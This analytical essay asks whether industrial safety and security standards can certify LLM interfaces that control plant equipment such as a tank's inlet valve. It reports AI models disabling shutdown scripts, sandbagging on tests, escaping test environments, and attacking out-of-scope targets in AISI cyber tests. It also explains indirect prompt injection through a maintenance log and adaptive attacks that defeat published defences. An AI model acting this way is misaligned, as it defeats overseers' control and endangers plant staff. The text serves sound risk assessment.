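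Neither vendor could have listed this hazard without knowing about the other's product. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, 2026) recognises the general problem, noting that emergent group behaviour among AI-controlled machines, for example on industrial production lines, can turn one machine's fault into a system-wide failure. The plant's own hazard workshop might catch the conflict between the interface and the pump, as long as somebody in the room knows about both agents and the engineers repeat the workshop when either agent changes.

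Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety is an emergent property of whole systems. Whether a valve or an "open" command is safe depends on the rest of the plant. Emergence in this sense need not be surprising, since engineers can calculate how often a tank will overflow. But it does mean a standard for the model alone could not establish that the plant is safe, even if the model never did anything unexpected.

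### Why a list of hazards is incomplete

A standard written as a list of hazards can include only what its writers have experienced or imagined. The Chinese framework is revised yearly, which is fast for such a document, and its 2026 edition is the third. It has a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, which the committee drew from industry reports. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, some deliberately performed worse after detecting a test, and some broke out of test environments into real systems. Listing these behaviours helps organisations that encounter them later, but not the one where a behaviour first appears.

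Testing for a longer list of hazards also helps, within limits. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ForesightSafety Bench* that earlier safety benchmarks concentrate on known hazards. Their benchmark has 94 categories, some of them for industry and infrastructure. Nearly all the models they tested did well on long-studied problems such as harmful content, but considerably worse on newer ones such as risky autonomous action. They suggest that developers have trained models against the familiar problems, and that the models have largely learned to avoid sensitive wording without working out the consequences of an action. An instruction such as "Open inlet valve for filling" contains no sensitive wording, even when following it would be dangerous. The benchmark may well give earlier warning of some failures, but it cannot show that its categories cover every hazard.

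Hazard analysis of a physical process has an advantage here. A tank overflows only if more liquid enters than it can hold, and engineers can protect against that without listing every reason why the inlet valve might be open. Whether the cause is a misread sentence, a bad log entry or something nobody has thought of, a float switch can close the valve. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for what the plant can do than for what the model can do.

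### Why intent is hard to verify

A standard could avoid lists by stating the required behaviour in general terms, such as "the system shall follow the operator's intent". Most people would agree with that requirement, but a laboratory would struggle to test it.

Suppose the tank is 95 per cent full and the operator types "Open inlet valve for filling". She presumably doesn't want an overflow, which is a reason to refuse, but she may know that the sensor reads high or that a colleague is about to drain the tank. Her intent can't be determined from the command or the sensor data, and she may not have thought about it precisely herself. Testers have to decide on the right response to each test case before they can score the interface. After enough cases, they will have written the detailed specification that the general phrase was supposed to replace.

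Scoring adds another source of disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models grade the same 100 completions for misalignment, their grades agreed only moderately (0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Grading whether an output matched somebody's intent requires similar judgement. By contrast, anyone with the plant's records can check whether an "open" command left the interface while the level was above 90 per cent.

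Tests in 2026 showed that agents may not stay within their assigned scope even when people try to state it clearly. On 28 September, AISI published results from simulated cyber tests of three OpenAI models, with the safeguards that normally block attacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which a busy shift supervisor might well say too. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

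AISI then rewrote the instructions to state exactly which parts of the environment were in scope, but the model still occasionally attacked targets outside them. Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an AISI report of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two of its cyber tests in July 2026. None of the actions against real people and organisations succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm.

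Both sets of tests asked models to hack something, which is a very different task from filling a tank. A model that can only send "open" or "close" to a single valve also has few ways to exceed its task. The results are more relevant to an agent that can use the plant's maintenance software, email and internet connection, because nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone.

### Behaviour that changes under test

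Even a good specification is of limited use if the model follows it mainly during tests. A model shows evaluation awareness if it can tell a test from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a name to the resulting gap in behaviour on the same task. For the tank, a simple version is

evaluation differential = P(wrong opening | looks like real use) − P(wrong opening | looks like a test)

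If the interface wrongly opens the valve for 1 in 1,000 unsafe requests that look like tests and 1 in 100 that look real, the differential is 0.009, and the test results understate the danger by a factor of ten.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study of scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, and the rate of these actions fell from around 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often recognised the tests, and that the researchers showed that this partly caused the lower rates. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the models believing they are being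 tested. Apollo Research concluded that any training against scheming should work whether or not a model realises it is being tested.

Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones. The scores measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer.

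Developers also check whether models mention being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* cites an alignment test in which Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts. A low rate is not very reassuring, because a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges.

Evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed the rate of covert actions, and a study of openly available reasoning models in which the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on their answers. The direction of the effect can also vary. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because nothing there has real consequences. AISI calls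 this awareness the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results, so the 29.2 per cent figure could be too high or too low for real use.

The tank's interface is probably one of the easier systems to test realistically. It receives a sentence and perhaps a level reading, so engineers can replay commands from an ordinary shift and change only the level. A test of an agent with broad access to a plant is much harder to disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some high-stakes tasks may themselves reveal that they are tests, because a model could reasonably suspect that nobody would use it for them yet.

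### Can a standard do without prediction?

Defenders of standards can reply that a standard does not have to predict a model's behaviour to limit the model's outputs, require monitoring and make vendors report incidents.

Limits on outputs are the best of these options for the tank. A standard could require an ordinary program between the LLM and the controller to reject every "open" command when the tank is more than 90 per cent full. This works whether the command comes from emergent misalignment, a misunderstood sentence or an undiscovered cause, provided the level reading is correct and the model can't bypass or alter the program. But somebody still has to know which outputs are dangerous, as with the cleaner in the empty tank. Output limits also do little when the model only gives advice or writes control code, because wrong advice can look like any other sentence. A short list of permitted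 outputs would remove most of the reason for using an agent with access to email and the internet.

Monitoring catches some failures that no rule anticipates, but only if people can recognise them and have time to respond. If a tank takes four minutes to go from 90 per cent full to overflowing, a weekly review of the logs is too late, but an alarm might be fast enough if an operator is nearby. AISI thinks monitoring may be needed to prevent harm from models such as GPT-6 Astra, but warns that it could become less reliable as models become harder to oversee.

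Incident reporting works more slowly and benefits plants other than the one that had the incident. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable when assessing GPT-6 Astra, which supports making such reports compulsory. However, AISI also calls spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". Reporting cannot solve this problem because it starts only after a failure has occurred, and the first failure at a solvent tank may cause a fire.

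Ordinary software also surprises its makers, as in the A320 accident at Warsaw. AI is not the only software that behaves differently under test, either. Volkswagen's diesel engine software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Anyone who requires perfect foresight before accepting an LLM should in fairness require it of a conventional controller too, and would have to reject both.

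Still, the comparison is less favourable to LLMs than it first appears. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test-detecting code on purpose, and investigators could find it. The tank's conventional controller may unexpectedly open the valve at the wrong time, but it cannot do something unrelated, such as send an email. Engineers who find the cause can usually correct a particular line of code, but nobody can point to a line in GPT-4o that connects insecure code with statements about wanting to rule the world. A vendor who trains that behaviour away may not know whether it is gone or only rarer.

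## How much safety testing can demonstrate

The third premise is that checks before use can show that a system meets its requirements. When a model passes every test, the fault that worried the testers may be absent or too rare for the tests to have triggered. If a requirement sets a probability of failure, engineers can calculate how many tests they need. For a large model, other parts of showing that it meets the requirement are often harder than running that many tests.

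### Tests without a failure

The tank's high-level trip may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which is a PFD of 0.0005. Suppose engineers simulate n demands and the trip closes the valve every time. If the demands are independent and the true PFD is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is no higher than p, the engineers need a test so long that a trip with a PFD of p would get through it only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

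n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The engineers need about 5,990 demands without a failure to make this claim about the tank's trip. If the trip fails once, they need about 9,490 in total. The same formula gives the test length for each SIL.

| SIL | PFD to rule out | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 or more | 29 | 44 |
| 2 | 0.01 or more | 299 | 459 |
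| 3 | 0.001 or more | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 4 | 0.0001 or more | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A trip that meets the plant's requirement can still fail the test. For example, a trip with a PFD of 0.0001, five times better than the plant needs, has about a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 5,990 demands.

### The Sizewell B test

Engineers ran a test of this size on the primary protection system at Sizewell B, the software that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described plans to test a representative set of the equipment with a purpose-built test harness. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the final version went through 5,000 simulated demands. The test supported a claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that the PFD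 was at most 0.001.

That target was modest because the reactor also has its computer-free backup. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe what is evidently the same test, though they do not name the reactor. They say the operator volunteered the test outside the licensing process, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo say it was part of a programme that the regulator required.

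Conditions for testing were unusually good. A simulator could produce demands that resembled real ones in kind and frequency. The correct response was nearly always to shut the reactor down, so a failure was easy to recognise. The system also reset after each shutdown, so every test started from the same state.

If the software had failed, the regulator would have insisted on a repair, and someone would have had to decide how long the next test should be. Littlewood and Wright point out that even poor software will eventually pass the original test if it gets enough attempts, so their rule takes the earlier failure into account. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system must complete 5,635 more demands without failing. If it comes on the 4,602nd, the system must complete 2,033 more.

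This calculation assumes that the repair introduces no new fault. That assumption is tolerable when a programmer corrects one line of code. But retraining an LLM can change its behaviour on many other requests, so the earlier successes are much weaker evidence of how the retrained model will perform.

Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating a system that has passed as though its PFD were exactly the target. A better question is how likely it is to get through its working life. If the engineers start with no opinion about the PFD, and the system then passes n tests, the chance that it handles the next m demands without failing is

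(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 5,990 successes, the tank's trip has a 99.95 per cent chance of handling the three demands expected in thirty years. If a vendor sells the same trip to 2,000 plants, they will have about 6,000 demands between them in that time, and the chance that none ends in an overflow is only about 50 per cent.

### One failure in a billion hours

To show with 95 per cent confidence that continuously operating equipment fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years.

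Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the usual ways around the limits of testing do not help enough. They considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for one failure is over a million years when testing a single copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

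They also examined whether developers could find and fix faults until the software was good enough. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 98 per cent per input after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the flight target, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

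*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 1993 that nobody can confirm such extreme reliability for software. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

Testing takes much less time for a system that is rarely used. Butler and Finelli calculated that if an input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. The tank's chat interface is closer to this case. If a dangerous request arrives once a year and the LLM is the only safeguard, the LLM's PFD must be at most 0.00005. Demonstrating this takes about 60,000 failure-free tests, or 17 hours at one second each. The difficulty is showing that the results predict how the LLM will handle a real dangerous request at the plant.

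### What has to be true of the tests

Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508 attaches to the zero-failure calculation for a rarely used system. The test inputs must have the same distribution as real demands, the runs must be independent, testers must have an adequate way to detect failures, and there must be more than 100 runs, all without failure. A reactor protection system can meet these conditions, but most of them are hard to meet with an LLM.

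A test of 6,000 requests provides less evidence if the results depend on one another. Suppose testers write 20 versions of each of 300 requests. If the interface always treats the versions of a request alike, the test contains only 300 independent results and supports a PFD of 0.01 instead of 0.0005. In practice, results would differ somewhat between versions, so the right figure is probably between the two. Zhao lists other sources of dependence, such as earlier turns in a conversation or documents that several requests share. A plant can remove some of this dependence by starting a new session for every command, both in the test and in use.

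The test requests must also resemble those operators will type, with each kind appearing about as often as it will in use. Engineers at a nuclear plant can list the events that call for a shutdown, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, and estimate how often each occurs, but nobody has such a list of the ways an operator might ask for a tank to be filled.

Zhao therefore argues that a model's reliability depends on who uses it and under what conditions. GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. It would answer about 87 per cent of questions correctly for a user who asks nine easier questions for every harder one, and about 59 per cent for a user who asks nine harder questions for every easier one.

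Small differences in how a prompt is written can also affect test results. Zhao cites research by Sclar and colleagues in which format changes that preserved a prompt's meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is a small, old model, and newer ones may well be less sensitive to formatting. Zhao's article is a research agenda with no new measurements, and Zhao acknowledges that nobody has validated the proposed framework as a whole.

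An incomplete set of test requests limits what testers can claim, however many tests they run. If one dangerous request in 1,000 is of a kind nobody thought to test, and the interface always gets it wrong, the PFD is at least 0.001. A SIL 3 claim would therefore require testers to know that such requests make up less than one in 1,000 dangerous requests. It is hard to see how anyone could know this about free text, though a plant could come closer by restricting operators to a short list of phrases.

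Somebody also has to recognise the failures. This is easy for the tank, because an ordinary program can compare each command with the level. It is much harder when the LLM gives advice or writes control code, and testers often use another LLM as the judge. If the judge misses half the failures, 5,990 clean results support a PFD of only 0.001. Human reviewers miss failures too. In a study by Zhou and colleagues that Zhao cites, people overlooked some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions.

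A test result applies only to the configuration that the testers used. For an LLM, this includes the model, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the filters and any documents the model retrieves. The result also carries over to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test, which a model that can recognise tests may not do.

Black-box testing could plausibly support the reliability figure for SIL 1 for a narrow interface that resets after every command. SIL 2 would also require restricted phrasing and good records of how operators use the interface. Either claim would cover only the probability of failure, not the development techniques that IEC 61508 also prescribes.

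### What benchmark scores leave out

Vendors more often quote benchmark scores, which are useful for comparing models but usually meet few of these conditions. Benchmark writers tend to choose difficult tasks because those show differences between good models, and the mix of tasks may not resemble any real job.

A score is also only an estimate. Two errors in 200 questions give a score of 99 per cent, but the true error rate could be about 3 per cent even if the questions were representative. Zhao gives the example of a hypothetical customer-support system that is allowed to fail seriously in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations. Testers estimate the rate at 1.8 per cent, with an upper bound of 2.9 per cent. Because the upper bound exceeds the limit, the evidence does not yet justify accepting the system, though a buyer who looked only at the estimate would accept it.

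The industrial part of ForesightSafety Bench is more relevant to the plant than most benchmarks. It covers eight sectors, including industry and critical infrastructure. For that sector, Tong and colleagues tested whether models would suggest unsafe control settings, explain how to bypass interlocks and alarms, or help to disrupt essential networks. GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers also put the requests inside five jailbreaks, which are ready-made prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

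| Model | Unsafe answers to direct requests | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.7% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 2% |

Of the 18 models with results for this sector, 12 gave no unsafe answers to direct requests, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave none to jailbreak attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on jailbreak attempts than on direct requests, perhaps because the jailbreaks are well known and make a harmful request more obvious.

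The unsafe-answer rates of zero are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The results for direct requests rise in steps of 3.33 percentage points, which suggests that each sector has 30 requests. A model that gives no unsafe answers to 30 requests could still have a true unsafe-answer rate of 9.5 per cent. The jailbreak results seem to come from 150 trials that are not independent, because they use the same 30 requests in five different wrappers.

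More test requests would narrow that range, but it still would not be a failure rate for a plant. The benchmark measures whether a model helps with dangerous requests, rather than the ordinary ones the tank's operator makes.

### Evidence beyond black-box tests

British nuclear practice supplements black-box testing with other evidence. In slides, EDF Energy (2024) describes an assessment of the manufacturer's development process and separate checks by the plant's owner. The owner can choose from measures such as code analysis, commissioning tests, records of prior use and statistical testing. Several of these have a weaker equivalent, or none, for an LLM.

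**Prior evidence** can shorten a test. Suppose that before testing, engineers have good grounds for a confidence θ that the PFD is no higher than some very low value ε. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Zhao names as a candidate for LLMs, combines this belief with the worst assumptions consistent with it. After n successes, the confidence that the PFD is no higher than p is at least

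θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the engineers are 90 per cent confident before testing that the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at most 0.00005, they need only about 1,660 successful tests to be 95 per cent confident that it is at most 0.0005. If they start with 10 per cent confidence, they need about 11,400. For a conventional trip, reviews of the code and the specification might justify starting with 90 per cent confidence. For an LLM, nobody can derive that confidence from the design, so prior evidence alone cannot support any safety integrity level (SIL).

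Engineers may also start with different beliefs about a model's reliability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a range of starting beliefs and reports the range of conclusions that follows. The method groups related tasks, so that results on one inform estimates for similar ones, and weights each task by how often the user needs it. The output includes the chance that the LLM will complete a given number of future tasks without failing.

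In a simple version of the idea, one engineer expects the interface to fail once in 10 dangerous requests, and another expects it to fail once in 1,000. After 100 requests without a failure, their estimates might be one in 110 and one in 1,100, which still differ tenfold. After 6,000, they are about one in 6,000 and one in 7,000. The full method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents whose earlier actions affect later ones. The method also requires the plant to supply realistic weights for the tasks.

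**A second model** adds less assurance than people might expect. Suppose an overflow requires two different LLMs to make the same mistake, and each passes 3,000 tests. Engineers cannot assume that the two fail independently. Bishop and Povyakalo show that, in the worst case, both fail on exactly the same demands, so the tests count only as a single set of 6,000, which supports a PFD of 0.0005. This could still nominally fall within SIL 3, but both sets of tests would have to cover the same missing kinds of request.

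Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that a system behaves correctly for every input in a stated range. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues produced such proofs for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Each neuron could be on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so their program had to rule out many at once. Later tools handle much larger image networks, but they usually prove only that small changes to a particular image don't change the network's answer.

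LLMs have billions of parameters, far too many for these tools to prove comparable properties of a whole model. A proof also needs an exact description of the inputs, and nobody has a formula for every sentence that means "fill the tank". Formal verification therefore cannot currently support any SIL claim for the chat interface's LLM. For a small network that reads only level and flow, a proof could contribute to a SIL 2 or SIL 3 claim, though the current edition of IEC 61508 discourages AI above SIL 1.

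Simulation lets engineers test the interface under dangerous conditions without endangering anybody, such as a tank at 95 per cent with a failed sensor and a pump that has just stopped. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* reports a way to estimate reliability by running software on simulated hardware, which could allow very many tests at once. Running tests in parallel saves time but does not reduce the number required. Simulation can support the same SIL as other black-box testing if the simulated tank and operators are realistic enough.

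**Staged operation** tests the interface on real requests, which solves the problem of making test inputs realistic. The interface might first run in shadow mode, where it receives every request but has no connection to the valve. Engineers compare its commands with what the operators did, then let it act under supervision, and only later on its own. The drawback is that dangerous requests are rare. If 100 plants each receive one dangerous request a year, it takes just over a year to pass the minimum of 100 cases, which is enough for the SIL 1 figure. It takes three years for SIL 2 and 60 years for the tank trip's 0.0005.

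The model would have to stay the same throughout the three-year SIL 2 trial, but vendors usually release a new one well before the trial would end. A single wrong command during the trial would extend it to about 470 dangerous requests, or nearly five years.

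## Security standards and deliberate attack

Tests and trials estimate how often the tank's interface fails on operators' ordinary requests. An attacker will make different requests, so this failure rate provides very little evidence for the fourth premise, that an attacker cannot invalidate the results of the checks.

### From the average input to the worst one

Suppose one wording in 100,000 always makes the interface open the valve, even on a nearly full tank. If operators choose their words at random, this fault adds 0.00001 to the probability of failure on demand (PFD), a fiftieth of the plant's limit of 0.0005. A test of 5,990 requests has a 94 per cent chance of missing it. But an attacker who knows the wording can use it to open the valve every time.

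The risk in ordinary use is an average over all inputs, Σ P(x) F(x). An attacker's chance of success is closer to

max F(x), for x in A

where A is the set of inputs that the attacker can get to the model. P(x), which describes how often each input occurs in normal use, has dropped out. The plant can try to make F small for every input, which nobody can verify for free text, or it can make A smaller, which is what many ordinary security controls do.

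An attacker doesn't need to know the right wording in advance. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300. The plant could raise an alarm after a few failed attempts, but an attacker who can buy the same product can practise on it elsewhere.

Deliberate attack undermines two other parts of the safety calculation. The estimate that a dangerous request arrives once a year does not apply to an attacker who waits until the tank is nearly full. Engineers also multiply the failure probabilities of the controller and the trip because a single fault is unlikely to disable both, but an intruder can disable both on purpose. In 2017, intruders put malware on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Staff found it after some of those controllers shut the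 process down.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

Security engineers therefore tend to specify the kind of attacker a system should withstand, rather than a failure rate. IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial control system security, takes this approach.

The plant's owner divides the site into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and identifies the conduits (communication links) between them. At the tank, the controller and the operator's screen could share a zone, while the high-level trip and the business network each have their own. The owner then assesses what an attacker could do in each zone and sets a target security level (SL).

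| SL | Attacker that the zone should withstand | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody in particular: casual or accidental misuse | An employee sends a command from the wrong screen |
| 2 | Someone with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation | A former contractor tries old passwords |
| 3 | Someone with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial control | A criminal group that understands the controller's protocol |
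| 4 | As for 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation | A team working for a hostile state |

The levels apply separately to seven groups of requirements, including user identification, system integrity and restricted data flow. A zone might need SL 3 for data flow but only SL 1 for confidentiality. The owner compares each target level with the level the installed equipment achieves and adds protection where the equipment falls short. Other parts of the series cover how vendors develop products and what individual components must be able to do.

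Security levels resemble safety integrity levels but don't specify a probability of failure. A SIL 3 trip may fail on at most one demand in 1,000, whereas an SL 3 zone has defences suited to a certain kind of attacker, with no estimate of how often that attacker would get through.

The kinds of attacker are also changing. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said at the launch of its 2026 review that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale and pace that was once unimaginable (Professional Security, *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*). Someone with general skills and a capable AI model may soon be able to do much of the work that is assumed at SL 3 to need specialist knowledge. An owner who chose SL 2 a few years ago should probably reconsider that choice.

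The server that runs the tank's LLM fits this scheme easily, since it needs accounts, logs and network rules like any other server. The LLM itself fits badly because a conduit's protections control only which devices may communicate and in what format. A contractor's note in the maintenance log comes from a legitimate account, over a permitted link, as ordinary text. If the LLM reads the note and opens the valve because of it, the contractor has in effect sent a command into the control zone without any firewall malfunctioning.

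An owner applying IEC 62443 to the interface should therefore draw a conduit from every source the LLM reads to every device it can command. The drawing may well show that a log fifty people can edit is linked directly to the inlet valve.

### What EN 304 223 requires

The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), deals directly with the security of AI. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published it on 15 January 2026 after national standards bodies voted to approve it, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to a UK government code of practice and to guidelines from the UK and US cyber agencies. The standard has 13 principles in five phases.

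| Phase | Principles | One of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1 to 4: staff awareness, design for security, threats and risks, human responsibility | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs |
| Secure development | 5 to 9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | Publish cryptographic hashes of model components, so that recipients can detect tampering |
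| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | Tell users about limitations and possible failures |
| Secure maintenance | 11 and 12: updates, monitoring | Log what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13: disposal | Securely delete data and configuration details |

The introduction lists data poisoning, model obfuscation and indirect prompt injection as risks that set AI apart from traditional software. Data poisoning means planting malicious examples in the training data. The standard does not define model obfuscation. The provision on threat modelling adds model inversion, in which an attacker works out sensitive training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference, which reveals whether a given record was in the training data. These last two threaten privacy, and a plant operator worried about an overflow has less reason to care about them.

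Prompt injection falls under a broader requirement to design and implement AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", but none of the numbered provisions mentions it by name.

An auditor could easily check much of the standard, such as whether the vendor has an inventory of its models and data, a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and a record of a security test before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* lists 72 trackable items in the specification that preceded the standard, which suits it to a checklist.

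The requirement to withstand attacks is much harder to audit, because the standard doesn't say which attacks to test, how many attempts to make or how many attacks must succeed for the model to fail. Read strictly, the requirement would probably exclude every LLM that reads text from outsiders. A lenient auditor could accept a model after its vendor had tried ten known attacks and blocked them all.

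Several provisions that would strengthen the evidence are only recommendations. Vendors and plants "should" use independent security testers, and vendors "should" treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. A plant can make both mandatory by writing them into its contract.

A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard, but the standard lists it as a reference that is not required for conformity. Two assessors could therefore choose different methods and reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same chat interface. The standard's Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation, so following the standard brings no presumption of conformity.

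A provision in the ETSI standard on AI security warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after developers and operators have applied controls. A plant manager should rely on this warning rather than on the stronger assurance from Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee responsible for the standard. He said the work meant that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient, trustworthy and secure by design, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*.

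### Controls that carry over from other software

Much of what protects an AI system is ordinary computer security, and a certificate can be very useful here. If the plant requires each operator to log in, a stranger on the network cannot type commands into the chat interface. If it checks the model file against the vendor's hash, nobody can replace the file with a tampered copy unnoticed. Logs let investigators see who asked for what.

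ETSI has a separate specification, TS 104 033, for the data centres and edge computers that run AI. It prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). It also covers secure start-up, isolation between customers who share a chip, and a "bill of materials" that records how a model was developed and trained. Most of these controls work the same way for an LLM as for a payroll program. An assessor can test the ban on remote root access by trying to log in as root from outside.

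All of them could work perfectly while the genuine model, on a well-protected server, reads a malicious note in the maintenance log.

### Why prompt injection has no complete defence

The malicious note in the maintenance log is indirect prompt injection. The attacker, who never uses the AI system, puts text in something the system later reads, such as a document, an email or the comment field of a sensor log, and the system treats that text as an instruction.

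Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text from a web form ends up as part of a command to a database. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. An LLM has no such separation, because it receives the vendor's instructions, the operator's request and the contents of the log as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next.

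Developers can label the log as data, train the model to prioritize the vendor's instructions, or scan the log for suspicious phrases. The first two make the model less likely to obey a planted instruction but do not guarantee that it won't. Scanning can also miss planted instructions, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated the way SQL injection has been, and advises against using an LLM where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

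The NCSC has held a version of this view for some time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Issues Cyber Warning Over AI Chatbots*, published in the early days of ChatGPT, reports that the agency knew of no "surefire mitigations". The magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, still called the problem unsolved in June 2026. Fogel works for an AI security company, which benefits from such warnings, but he gives the same explanation as the NCSC.

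Measurements support them and show how easily a test can mislead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. The original tests had largely used fixed lists of attacks or weak search methods. A laboratory that tests the tank's interface with a fixed list would make the same mistake. Models and defences have improved since 2025, so adaptive attacks may succeed less often now, but a low success rate for old attacks would not show that.

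Fogel also warns that an allow-list, a list of the only commands an agent may use, has sometimes helped attackers, because the commands they needed were already on it. In the tank example, "open inlet valve" has to be on the list, but it is also the command that causes the overflow. To be useful, the check has to include the liquid level.

A popular rule of thumb from Simon Willison, which Fogel discusses, is that prompt injection becomes critically exploitable when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Fogel says that attacks have worked with only two of the three. The rule leaves out the ability that matters most for physical damage, which is the ability to control equipment. An attacker can flood a tank without getting data out of the plant, as long as the LLM reads something the attacker wrote and can move a valve.

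A plant can limit the consequences. David C recommends ordinary, non-LLM safeguards that restrict what the system can do. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If a contractor is allowed to write in the maintenance log but not to open the inlet valve, an LLM that has just read the log should not be able to open the valve either. The plant could also give the LLM only the numerical level, since a number such as "95" cannot contain a hidden instruction. An intruder could still falsify the number, but that is a familiar problem in industrial security.

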